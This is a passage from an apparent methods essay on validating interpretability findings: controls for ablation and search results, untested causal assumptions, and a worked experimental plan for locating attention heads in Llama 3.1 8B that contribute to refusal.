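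Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues had a real case of a control changing the conclusion. Setting their strongest latent to zero increased the model's error in direction by 0.034°. Removing unrelated latents that were active about equally often increased it by 0.024°. The model evidently represents the property this latent tracks but makes almost no use of it when predicting direction. (Replacing the whole representation with its average changed the predicted direction by about 56°.)

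They also had a latent with a large effect and no clear meaning. Its average activation rose with the event's brightness, and setting it to zero increased the error by 15° on bright events. But moving it in either direction from its normal value made the predictions worse. This would happen if any disturbance to the latent put the network in an unfamiliar state, so it is poor evidence that the model uses the latent as a measure of brightness. Researchers working on language models could run the same check by both weakening and strengthening the selected components.

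Mahdavi and colleagues came closest to a cluster control by using the fly's symmetry. The published walking circuit consists of the input and output neurons plus three others, each with a partner of the same type on the other side of the body. Replacing any of the three with its partner destroyed the walking rhythm as completely as deleting it. This is much stronger evidence than the failure of random replacements. But replacing one of the three with a neuron of another type gave the loss of 0.078 mentioned above, which exceeds a limit of 0.05 but not one of 0.10, so whether a set is the only one that works can depend on how much loss the researcher tolerates.

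### Extra checks for coarse-to-fine searches

A search that starts with layers needs two more checks. The first is to repeat the same search with heads assigned to groups at random, keeping the number and size of the groups unchanged (32 groups of 32 for 1,024 heads). If this finds equally strong heads with the same number of evaluations, grouping by layer gave no advantage, and the search's success is no evidence that the important heads are concentrated in particular layers. The repeated search can also find heads that the original missed, such as two in the same layer that cancel each other out, because they would rarely land in the same random group.

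Mahdavi and colleagues include this control in their method for connectome models (simulations built from a map of an animal's neurons and their connections), where the groups start from cell classes. They want to use it to separate the benefit of searching in groups from the benefit of the biological knowledge in the labels, but they report no result for it.

Reported comparisons with random removal show why a search needs such controls. In one model of the nerve cord, removing 276 neurons chosen by the search reduced performance by 0.490, and removing 276 random neurons reduced it by 0.502, so the search did little better than random selection. In a model of the whole nervous system, removing 62,844 chosen neurons reduced performance by 0.007, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 0.727.

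In another version of the nerve-cord model, the search could remove every neuron except the input and output neurons, which it was not allowed to remove and which reproduced 95% of the response on their own. Similarly, when a search for sufficient heads leaves all feedforward blocks intact, the components outside the search may produce much of the behavior without any of the searched heads. The researcher should therefore report the score with all the searched heads disabled.

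The second check is to open a random sample of the discarded groups and test every component inside. Suppose that a search keeps 8 of 32 layers, and that 8 of the 24 discarded layers contain an important head. Testing three random discarded layers in full would miss all of those heads 28% of the time. Testing seven would reduce this to about 3% but require 224 evaluations. The search and its permuted version take 288 evaluations each, so the total would be 800, not far below the 1,024 needed to test every head. A researcher studying heads may as well skip the coarse step. The checks are more useful for neurons, where testing every component isn't feasible.

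### Assumptions that the usual scores leave untested

Even a well-controlled effect supports a causal explanation only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often report a good validation score instead of stating those assumptions. The first two columns below follow their list, and the third gives a suggested test for each.

| Usual evidence | Untested assumption | Possible test |
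|---|---|---|
| Patching a component changes the answer | The effect takes the proposed route, not a parallel or normally inactive one | Patch again with the route blocked |
| Steering with a latent changes behaviour | The latent is a basic unit, not one of many ways to divide up the activations | Look for the same latent in a second autoencoder |
| A proposed algorithm aligns well with the model's activations | The fitting procedure found a real correspondence | Fit the same algorithm to a randomly initialised model |
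| Ablating a probed component has an effect, or has none | The concept is concentrated there and ablation removes all of it | Ablate the whole cluster |

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* used the first of these tests. The researchers intervened on a neuron, then repeated the intervention while keeping one head's contribution to the final position at its normal value. The part of the effect that disappeared must have gone through that head.

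Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. They also want authors to list the assumptions in a numbered section, say what evidence would count against each one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they examined had such a section. They report the same result for an audit of 30 more papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell what sections the papers contained. Lin and Liu accept that a required section could become boilerplate. For a shortlist of components, the most useful disclosure is probably which alternative sets the researcher tested.

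### A plan for 1,024 heads

Suppose a researcher wants to find heads in Llama 3.1 8B that contribute to refusal and has 600 harmful prompts, each with a harmless version. The score measures the model's tendency to begin its response with a refusal. The researcher uses 300 prompts for screening, 100 for pruning and 200 for the final tests. One evaluation means running one altered version of the model on all the prompts for that step. The evaluation counts exclude a few runs of the unaltered model. The example assumes that 12 heads pass the screen.

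| Step | Evaluations | Prompts in each |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off each head in turn | 1,024 | 300 |
| Repeat the selection on 99 shuffled versions of the results | 0 | – |
| Repeat it on 100 random halves, and keep heads that make the top 20 in at least 75 | 0 | – |
| Find the heads that correlate with each survivor | 0 | – |
| Prune 12 heads to 8, leaving out one at a time | 42 | 100 |
| Switch off the 8, then 99 random, 99 matched and 99 cluster sets | 298 | 200 |
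| Restore the 8 in runs on the harmless versions, then 99 matched sets | 100 | 200 |

Each prompt in this screen has one score with a head on and another with it off, so instead of shuffling labels, the researcher swaps those two scores on a random selection of prompts, for all heads at once, and finds the largest average drop again. A head passes if its real drop exceeds at least 95 of the 99 shuffled maxima. This step and the random halves need no new runs if the researcher saved every head's effect on every prompt. To find correlated heads, the researcher can reduce each head's output to one number, its position along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The researcher then builds each cluster set by replacing the selected heads with unselected members of their clusters.

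The plan takes 1,464 evaluations, or 391,000 runs. The screen accounts for 307,200 of those runs, so all the checks together add only a little over a quarter to its cost. What the researcher can write depends on how far the heads get:

| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| No head beats the shuffled maxima | "No single head had an effect distinguishable from noise on 300 prompts." |
| The 8 heads do no better than random sets on new prompts | "The effect found in screening did not hold up." |
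| They beat random sets but not matched ones | "Switching off these heads reduces refusal, but so does switching off similarly active heads in the same layers." |
| They beat matched sets but not cluster sets | "These groups of correlated heads contribute to refusal, and the eight listed are examples." |
| They beat all three | "These eight heads contribute more to refusal than the similar heads tested." |
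| Restoring them also beats restoring matched sets | "Restoring these heads also brings back part of the preference for refusal", with the percentage |

The researcher cannot conclude from any result that refusal is located in these eight heads, because the plan switches off only 298 of the about 3 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of eight heads from 1,024.
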